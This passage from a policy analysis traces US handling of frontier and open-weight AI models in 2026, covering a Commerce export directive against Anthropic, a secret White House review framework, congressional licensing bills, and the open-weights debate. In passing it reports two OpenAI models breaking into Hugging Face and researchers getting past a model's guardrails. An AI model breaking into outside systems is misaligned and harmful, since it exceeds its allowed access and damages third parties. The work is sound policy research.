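Ten days later, the government imposed a licence requirement through export controls. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, essentially its powerful Mythos 5 model with guardrails for public use. An American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way past the guardrails. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this raised fears that people could use the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models.

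On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at such short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

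Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce had regularly sent such letters to chip exporters about particular customers in China, but had never used one this broadly. Its reason for singling out Anthropic was unclear. Some people suspected a political motive because the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February.

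On 26 June a second letter restored access to Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic said these partners included American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained restricted. The same day, another developer released new models to a small group first, at the government's request. Commerce withdrew the whole directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

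The government could not have done any of this with published weights, but the shutdown took the models away from law-abiding customers along with everyone else. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist on a Commerce Department advisory committee, urged the government to lift the controls because defenders needed the best tools to find flaws before attackers did.

On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which it marketed as a model that any business could download and run without regard to borders, Lawfare reported. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models at hacking, so it did not replace Mythos 5. But foreign companies had a reason to prefer it, because Washington could not switch it off.

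### Whether hosted use is an export

Commerce's legal argument was new because earlier controls had concerned chips or weights. Someone who uses Fable 5 from abroad receives only text, and the weights stay on Anthropic's computers. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

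Under US export regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. The dispute is over whether answering a prompt "releases" the model. Harvard Law Review finds that reading a considerable stretch, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The Commerce Department stated in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release. Mayer Brown points out that the department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A pending bill would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not already have it.

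Commerce's best counterargument is distillation, in which someone trains a new model on a hosted model's outputs. If enough outputs let a rival copy a model's abilities, access may be almost as good as having the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Programmers can partly reconstruct source code from object code, the version a computer runs, yet releasing object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The comparison is persuasive as a reading of the regulations but weaker as a policy argument, because distilling a model may be much easier than rebuilding a large program.

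The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as instructions needed to make a controlled item. This theory would fit a ban on particular answers, but Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not identify any such items.

Commerce also relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Concern about those users hardly justifies restricting Canadians, though it was reasonable given the models' reported hacking abilities. On 23 June an American customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the directive a week later, which left the court little time to decide.

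| How a foreigner gets a leading US model | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private transfer of closed weights | Licence required, with an exception for partner countries | Licence required |
| Use of a hosted model | Allowed | Licence required |
| Download of published weights | Allowed | Not covered, since Anthropic had published neither model |

The government therefore restricted the kind of access that is hardest to classify as an export. Model weights are much easier to classify as technology, but the exclusion for public information applies once a developer publishes them.

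### Chinese open models and the letter of July 2026

Attention turned to open Chinese models in July, after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought the Trump administration was certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed firms. He also reported that Beijing was considering export limits that might cover open-weight models.

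Putting a developer on the Entity List could make it harder for the company to obtain American technology, but it would not by itself stop Americans from downloading the company's existing models. To stop those downloads, the government would need a different rule, perhaps one on imports or on what American businesses may use.

On 24 July more than 200 companies and organisations signed an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It opposes banning open weights and warns against "premature restrictions", but does not mention China. The signatories argue that open models lower costs, let customers keep control of their data and prevent dependence on one supplier. They concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on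 a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also defend distillation as a normal technique and want separate legal remedies for its unlawful use. According to SiliconANGLE, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter, saying that the world needs both closed and open frontier models.

The signatories included Microsoft, which had proposed licensing in 2023, and OpenAI, whose chief executive had done the same. Google and Meta also signed, but Anthropic did not. Many of the companies sell chips, cloud services or software that benefit from cheap models. This commercial interest does not make them wrong, but the letter contains no evidence that open models help defenders more than attackers. It relies heavily on the history of open-source software, a comparison Seger and colleagues had questioned three years earlier.

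### The review framework of August 2026

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House had finished the voluntary review framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents. Officials discussed the framework with technology companies on 4 August. Most of what the public knows about it comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

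*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking, but exempts American open-weight models. Developers of the covered models would submit them for testing before release. The most capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably qualify, while SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part. Companies and officials could disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption and adds that open models did not yet match the best closed American ones.

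The review is voluntary, but a company that refuses it has to consider how the government might respond. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping it would be risky, particularly if someone later found a safety problem. OpenAI delayed its newest models while officials completed the framework. Its rival Anthropic had already shut down two models after a Commerce Department directive gave it 90 minutes to comply.

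That pressure is harder to judge because the White House still had not released the framework in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wanted it published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Large companies therefore knew the rules before smaller competitors that might later have to follow them.

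### Comparison with the licensing proposals of 2023

Without a new law, the executive branch had obtained much of what supporters of structured access wanted for closed models. Leading companies were under pressure to submit models before release and give trusted groups access first. The table compares this with the scheme in *Frontier AI Regulation*, the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues.

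| | *Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023 | US federal practice by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Legislation, with licensing as one option | An executive order, existing export law and informal pressure |
| Risks covered | Severe risks to public safety | Mainly hacking |
| Standards | Experts from industry, universities and civil society help write them | Classified tests and an unpublished framework |
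| Testing before release | Compulsory | Voluntary, for leading closed models |
| Publishing weights | Only when sufficiently safe | No review of American open models |

Acting without a statute let the government go from a signed order to a finished framework in two months, whereas SB 1047 took nearly eight months to reach a veto. But the results are easy to reverse, since the next president can revoke the order and a court could reject Commerce's view of exports. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have given applicants a panel's decision within 60 days and a right of appeal, whereas Anthropic received a secret letter on a Friday evening.

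Policy differed most from the 2023 proposals in its treatment of model weights. The proposals would have restricted publishing weights more than hosting models, but by August 2026 federal review covered hosted models and not open-weight ones.

### Arguments over the exemption

The exemption has a practical justification. Open models were still behind the best closed ones, so tests of closed models could provide the early warning that NTIA had wanted. If a review delayed American open models, users could turn to Chinese ones. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* points out that a company can keep running an open model on its own machines when a network or cloud outage makes hosted models unavailable.

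Just Security's article on open-source models adds that export controls on them would require developers to check every user's identity, which would end open access. Determined foreigners could still get copies through theft or intermediaries, and the controls would not address domestic misuse. The article still recommends assessing each model and giving only vetted researchers access to the most dangerous ones, such as those that could help design biological weapons.

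Most arguments against banning open weights do not apply to testing them. Suppose two American companies finish models that are equally good at hacking. One plans to host its model, and the other plans to publish the weights. Under the reported framework, the government would ask the first company for up to 30 days of access and ask nothing of the second. Yet only the first company could withdraw its model if a problem appeared after release. A 30-day test would delay the second company but leave it free to publish.

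A supporter of the exemption could reply that a test is pointless unless officials are prepared to object, and that asking developers to wait may become a way of pressing them not to publish. This fear is reasonable after the events of June, but it is an argument for clear limits on the government's powers, and it applies equally to closed models.

Developers' own testing does not fill the gap. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) proposes four kinds of evaluation suited to open-weight models. Of the 37 model families it reviewed, released between January 2025 and April 2026, only one met all four standards, and most met none. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, objects to treating open-source AI as lawful or ethical just because it is open, and considers much of the talk of "democratization" a strategy for avoiding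 regulation. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of open release based on demonstrated safety and context.

An exemption based on ability would be easier to defend than one based on how a developer releases its model. If open models are harmless because they trail the frontier, a test for state-of-the-art hacking ability would already exclude them, and the separate exemption would matter only for an open model that had caught up. The administration may have seen this problem, since the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that open-weight models could face review later if their abilities jump. But an exempt developer has no reason to show the government its model before release, so officials might discover the jump only after the weights are public.

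## Release approval in bills before the US Congress, 2024 to 2026

The White House can press companies to submit models for review, but only Congress can give an agency lasting power to approve or refuse a release. Members of Congress proposed several ways to do this between April 2024 and December 2026, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. The effect on open developers would depend mostly on whether publishing weights counts as release and what a developer must show first.

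| Bill | Main sponsors | First public | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENFORCE Act | Michael McCaul | May 2024 | Approved by a House committee; lapsed January 2025 |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King | December 2024 | Introduced; lapsed January 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal | September 2025 | Introduced |
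| Great American AI Act | Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan | June 2026 | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan | July 2026 | Introduced; Trahan has since revised it |
| Anthropic's draft | None named | October 2026 | Leaked draft |
| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | November 2026 | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | December 2026 | Introduced |

### A licence with tiers

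In April 2024 Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King sent Senate leaders a framework for reducing extreme AI risks. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or meant for work in fields such as bioengineering and cybersecurity. Developers would have needed a licence before deploying such a model. The licensing body would have considered only whether the safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats were good enough.

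The licence would also have determined how widely the developer could share the model. A low-risk model could have been licensed for open-source release, and a riskier one only for vetted customers or limited public use. *Frontier AI Regulation* contained no separate licence for publishing weights, and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework of 2023 had no such tiers. The four senators' version was therefore the closest Congress had come to structured access, although it did not specify which test results would separate the tiers.

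The bill that grew from it, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The senators introduced the bill on 19 December 2024. It lapsed 15 days later when that Congress ended, and Romney retired at the same time.

### Export powers over open models

The ENFORCE Act got further. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it overwhelmingly in May 2024, but it never reached a vote of the full House. McCaul, the committee's Republican chairman, wanted to give the Commerce Department clear authority over exports of AI systems that threaten national security. The bill would have removed obstacles that the emergency sanctions law, which has an exception for informational materials, posed to controlling open-source models. It would also have let Commerce bar Americans from working with foreigners on dangerous systems.

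Anyone abroad can download published weights, so an export licence for a model could have worked as a licence to publish it. But export control is poorly suited to approving releases, because it regulates who receives a technology and has no natural place for a test that clears a model for everyone. The bill would also have been open to a First Amendment challenge.

### Testing as a condition of release

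In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that deployed such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to propose a permanent oversight system to Congress.

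The bill requires developers to participate before they release a model, but it does not require the model to pass. A developer of open-weight models could comply by giving officials the model and information about it before publishing the weights. Officials would then have access before release, which the EU's rules do not guarantee, but they would need some other power to stop a release they opposed.

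### Attempts to override state law

Other members of Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. To comply with Senate rules on what such a bill can contain, the Senate Commerce Committee made the moratorium a condition for receiving broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July.

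That winter, congressional leaders left a similar block on state AI laws out of the annual defence bill, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, since an executive order cannot repeal them.

The fight over a moratorium mattered less for published weights than for AI regulation in general. The main state bills after SB 1047 had shifted towards transparency, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted, so a moratorium would mostly have removed duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. It would have affected published weights if it had also stopped states from trying stricter rules later.

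Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, combined federal duties with an override of state laws in their Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026. The draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its override of state laws was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed it.

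### What the FRONTIER Act would require of open developers

Seven weeks after the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of it as a separate bill with four cosponsors from both parties, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives the bill's number as H.R. 9925. Its name, FRONTIER, stands for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting.

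The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats publishing weights as deployment, which it defines to include making a model available to others for "modification" or "copying". It also lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, a change in deployment that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that already hosted a model could not rely on its original assessment to publish the weights. Sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment, so a developer could give the weights to outside testers before publishing them.

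The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the main duties depend on a company's size over the previous three years:

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Duties include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | A public safety framework and a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation |

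A developer has to meet both tests. The Office of Rep. Obernolte presented the link to spending as a way to spare smaller innovators, but the revenue test could also exempt large developers of open models. A laboratory with rich backers could spend $2 billion on a model, give it away, earn almost nothing, and avoid the duties of a large developer, even though releasing the model for free would not make it safer. The company in the earlier example, which spent $200 million training a model that someone else altered, would also avoid those duties if it had no other large AI costs, though SB 1047 would have covered it.

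Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them. As training gets cheaper, the bill would cover fewer of the models at a given level of ability.

### Benefits that outweigh the risk

The independent organisations would assess whether a very large developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Catastrophic risk covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

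This standard gives an open developer a real chance to comply, because it can count the benefits of openness. But it compares a model's benefits with its risks, when the harder choice is often between publishing the model and hosting it. Suppose, with invented numbers on a common scale, that a model has these effects:

| | Expected benefit | Expected catastrophic harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
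| Hosted | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Published | 110 | 60 | 50 |

Both versions pass because the hosted version has 100 units of benefit and 5 of harm, and the published version has 110 of benefit and 60 of harm. Publication therefore adds 10 units of benefit and 55 of harm, so a regulator that weighed marginal risk would approve only the hosted version. The Commerce Department could ask assessors to make that comparison when it approved their methods, but the definition does not require it.

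The bill is stricter than NTIA's 2024 advice on another point. It excludes risks from information that people can find elsewhere, but only if the source is not a foundation model, so a developer could not excuse dangerous information by pointing to an older open model that gives the same answer. This largely avoids the moving baseline. However, the bill also counts weapons assistance only if it is help "that is not publicly available", and a developer might argue that a rival's downloadable model makes the help publicly available.

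Anyone who fine-tunes a published model would probably have few duties. The count of 10^26 operations includes later training of an existing model, so it might bring in a firm that adapts someone else's weights. But a firm that spent $40 million on this work would still be far below the $1 billion needed for the main duties. The original developer would have to consider foreseeable alterations, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes harm to which its deployment materially contributes.

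The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write its rules on safety frameworks, and large developers would have at least a year from enactment to publish their frameworks.

### The summer's incidents and the Senate in September

The same week that Obernolte introduced his bill, House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the proposal as a response to two OpenAI models breaking into Hugging Face. A kill switch suits that incident because OpenAI controlled the models, but it would not affect downloaded copies. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add rules on containing AI systems and hoped for committee work on the bill in September.

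On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within days. Negotiators wanted federal power to block unsafe models and a duty of care for AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

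Consumer and AI safety groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), objected to such a trade in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September. They wanted binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. Their letter did not mention model weights. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

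*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. The Senate usually speeds up a bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse, so the blocked attempts give little indication of how a full vote would have gone. They do show that alarm about AI was not enough for the bills to bypass the ordinary committee process.

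Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that, by October, a deal on a reported bill from the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar appeared to be a long way off. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had just released principles that included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

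### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic was also circulating its own bill to lawmakers, which Politico published on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might make preventing the release of a dangerous model legally harder, and that passing it could use up Congress's interest in the subject and forestall a stronger law.

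The second worry is plausible, since Congress rarely returns quickly to a subject it has just dealt with. But a weak law can create an agency and some expertise for a later Congress to build on. Hashim attributed the draft to Anthropic's business interests. The company had good reason to want clear limits on federal power after the export directive in June, though those limits could block justified orders as well as hasty ones.

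### Three bills with power to block a release

Three stronger proposals were before Congress by early December. According to Targeted News Service, Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released the text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. The third was Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

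| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Condition for release | Government approval | Meeting government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can block | No binding federal standards; the government can block |
| Party support | Democratic | Two Democrats and a Republican | Democratic; Obernolte had not formally joined |

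In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), written in September, Schiff had called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising ideas. His bill goes further by creating a full licensing system.

Whether a developer needs approval before release, or can release unless officials block it, matters most for published weights. Under the MONITOR Act, the weights stay private until officials decide, even if they are slow. If officials only have a power to block, a developer may publish before they act, as it may under the EU's rules. However, an approval system could hold back harmless models if the regulator has too few staff to review them promptly.

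An open-weight developer could get approval under the MONITOR Act if the condition were passing a test of what its model can do after fine-tuning. If approval instead required continuing control over the model, as the licence in the 2023 white paper did, the Act would in effect require hosted access for every model it covered.

### Whether the SAFE AI Act would end open release

The SAFE AI Act would require testing before a developer used a model internally or offered it to others, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. These powers apply to particular models and don't amount to a ban on open weights, but they could become one if the safety standards were strict enough. The Act is open to the objection many critics made to SB 1047, that it would end open release of powerful models.

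For a model that is safe only behind filters, like the one in the EU example, officials could let the developer host it but not publish its weights. If they required every covered model's safeguards to survive fine-tuning, no very capable model could meet the standard with current methods. A capable but harmless model could still pass if officials looked only at whether the altered version could cause serious harm.

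The sponsors describe a narrower power. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promised "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That promise covers emergency orders, but the objection is mainly about the ordinary standards for release. The sponsors' November statement does not mention open models. A clause requiring officials to weigh the benefits of openness would answer the objection better. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill included such a requirement, though its other criteria still left little room for publication.

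Liability could also discourage publication. The draft would hold developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This fits a case like the Hugging Face break-in better than one in which a criminal uses a model to plan an attack. The difficult case for open weights is a copy that a stranger has altered and runs as an agent. If the copy still counts as the original developer's model, the developer is liable for a system it cannot see or stop. Otherwise, the person harmed may have nobody to sue except an anonymous user.

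The draft also has the first provisions in Congress on the pace of AI development, according to Hashim and colleagues. CAISI could limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of the work, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These limits would apply before a company decided how to release a model, so it could not avoid them by keeping the weights private.

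Emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months. If open models stayed four to seven months behind closed ones, as the UK's AI Security Institute estimated for hacking, an open model published the day before the rules began would match closed models released 11 to 14 months after the law passed. Unless the Secretary used the emergency power, developers could publish models much more capable than the best ones available when Congress voted.

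### The end of the session

Any of these bills that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act with a month left, when the SAFE AI Act was still a draft open to comment. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which improves the prospects of all three bills, but each also needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In September he dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", then signed a voluntary accord on frontier models with the leading companies later that month.

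## Why mandates for structured access were mostly not adopted

By December 2026 no government had made structured access a general legal requirement for the most capable models. Officials gave some of their reasons in reports, veto messages and consultation papers. Other causes are inferred from who argued for what, and when. In the table, "stated" means officials gave the reason themselves, "reported" means journalists or lawyers attributed it to them, and "raised" means outsiders made the argument but there is no sign it decided the outcome. "Likely" marks an inference, and a dash means there is no clear evidence.

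| Possible cause | US federal government | California | New York | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin proof of added harm | Stated | Stated in part | – | Stated in part | – |
| Poor or short-lived thresholds | Stated | Stated | – | – | – |
| Organised opposition | Likely | Likely | Likely | – | Reported |
| Competition with other countries | Stated | Raised | – | Reported | Likely |
| Free-speech law | Raised | Raised | – | – | – |
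| Milder rules available | Stated | Likely | Likely | Stated | Likely |

In both US states, the legislature passed a ban on unreasonably risky releases, and the governor then kept it from becoming law. The legislators passed these bans despite having much the same limited evidence as the governors. Governors may worry more than legislators about losing a large industry, but this is a guess.

### Evidence and thresholds

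Weak evidence is the best-documented cause, because NTIA gave it as the reason for not restricting weights in 2024. But weak evidence does not by itself favour openness. According to Farahany, the legal scholar Daniel Ho thinks there is no good evidence for either openness or closure, and wants developers to report actual harms, as drug companies do. Uncertainty helped open developers mainly because publishing was already legal, so those who wanted a change had to justify it.

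The EU required developers of the largest models to investigate the risks themselves, without waiting for proof that the risks were real. This suggests that when evidence is weak, governments lean towards rules that produce more evidence.

As might be expected, stronger evidence of danger also brought licensing back in 2026. The incident that alarmed Congress that summer involved two closed OpenAI models, so although it showed that advanced models can do serious damage, it did not show how much danger publishing their weights would add. This may be why the new bills cover both hosted and open models.

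Problems with compute thresholds explain less of why these mandates failed. Newsom objected to SB 1047's focus on the largest models, then signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. New York and the EU also adopted compute thresholds. A badly placed threshold does more harm in a licensing law, where it can block a harmless model, than in a disclosure law, where it only creates some paperwork for a company. That could have made legislators warier of licensing, but if outdated thresholds were the main obstacle, there should have been fewer licensing bills in 2026 than in 2023.

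### Lobbying and Meta's case for open models

US lobbying records reveal little about what companies wanted. Federal filings list a company's total spending and the subjects its lobbyists raised, but not its position on those subjects or how much it spent on each. Meta's 2024 filings total about $24 million and OpenAI's about $1.8 million. Meta also lobbied on privacy, competition and children's safety, so its total does not show how much it spent defending open weights.

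In July 2024, when Meta published Llama 3.1, Mark Zuckerberg argued in an open letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", that open models spread the benefits of AI and keep power from concentrating in a few companies (quoted in LWN's *Zuckerberg*). He also argued that developers could adapt an open model, keep their data private and avoid depending on one supplier.

Zuckerberg also defended open models on safety grounds, arguing that outsiders can inspect them for accidental faults and that large institutions with more computing power can keep small-scale attackers in check. He thought closing American models would deny them to universities and small firms but not to China, whose spies could steal the weights. But the risk of theft supports better security at least as well as it supports publication, and more computing power does not obviously help a defender stop someone who is growing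 a pathogen.

Meta also had business reasons to release its models openly. It does not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away costs it little revenue. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing* reported that Zuckerberg called the limits Apple places on other companies' apps a major reason for his support of open AI. He did not want to depend on a rival's platform again. But a year later, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

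Organised opposition probably affected the outcome. In Europe, lawyers reported that domestic AI companies had pressed three governments to resist binding rules, and negotiators weakened the duties. But opposition cannot explain why licensing made no progress in 2023, when Microsoft and the head of OpenAI were asking for it.

The industry was more united by July 2026, when Microsoft and Nvidia promoted an open letter against restrictions on open weights. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) reports that none of the first 25 signatories sold a closed frontier model. OpenAI and Google signed within days, after coverage had focused mainly on their absence, according to *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026).

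Licensing bills returned a few months later. This is compatible with the explanation, because a senator can introduce a bill even if the industry opposes it. Opposition matters most when a bill is close to passing, and none of the 2026 bills had reached that stage.

### What DeepSeek R1 changed

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming, about four months after OpenAI first showed an o1 model to the public. R1's licence let anyone use, alter and sell it. A week later, Nvidia's market value fell by nearly $600 billion in one day.

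R1 was also well below the compute thresholds that legislators had chosen. DeepSeek built it on an earlier model, V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual approximation gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The compute used to train DeepSeek's V3 was a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of SB 1047's. The further training that turned V3 into R1 probably added little to this. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train.

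Before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the argument about China was mostly that publishing American weights would help a rival catch up. R1 gave opponents of mandates a better argument. If a Chinese company would publish a model nearly as good as the best American ones, withholding American weights would not keep such models from the public, and people who wanted an open model would use a Chinese one. Within two weeks of the release, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. Trump's AI Action Plan made support for open models federal policy in July, and OpenAI published gpt-oss in August.

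R1 also provided evidence for restricting access to model weights. DeepSeek made two of R1's smaller versions by training Meta's Llama models on R1's answers, so American weights helped a Chinese developer. Some US officials responded by considering limits on Chinese models. The Commerce Department considered blocking access to them in 2025, according to an Axios report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter*.

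DeepSeek's R1 cannot have caused the EU's compromise, NTIA's advice or the veto of SB 1047, because all three came before its release. It better explains later decisions, including the one in August 2026 to exempt American open models from federal review. But competition with China does not explain the return of licensing that autumn, when Chinese open models were closer to the frontier than ever.

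### Whether a ban would only move publication abroad

Opponents of restriction often say that under a national ban, developers would still publish weights, but in other countries. The July 2026 letter warned that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas", as Nellis reported for Reuters. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, adds that most of the capable open models are already Chinese. He argues that if American companies stopped releasing open models, the rest of the world would rely on models whose safety the United States has little influence over.

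The usual reply is that a leading country's rules still delay attackers. If the developer of the best model keeps its weights private, attackers have to wait for an open model to catch up. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that this takes four to seven months for hacking capabilities. Software companies can use those months to find and fix flaws. The delay helps less against a biological threat, since a vaccine or a better screening system may take years to develop.

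Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, accepts that export controls can buy time but doubts they do more. He cites a study of US export limits on China from 2007, which found that the limits cut imports of the targeted goods at first, but that the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the same technologies. Model weights are also much harder to control than machinery, because copying them costs almost nothing.

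However, the leading companies partly control how long the delay lasts. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot AI of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic has said that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If distillation on this scale shortens the delay, better checks on hosted models would lengthen it. Stout argues from the other side of the debate but also wants companies to police their own APIs. He thinks banning open models would shield companies from the consequences of poor security.

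The claim that a ban only moves publication abroad is about right for models that foreign developers can already match, but too strong for frontier models. It is a good reason to keep any restriction narrow. It cannot explain the EU's choices, because EU rules also apply to foreign developers that offer models there.

### Whether model weights are speech

The First Amendment would be an obstacle to requiring a licence to publish model weights only if courts treated weights as speech, and no court has decided whether they are. People who think weights are speech usually cite the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). The government had told Daniel Bernstein that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. The rules counted posting the source code online as an export.

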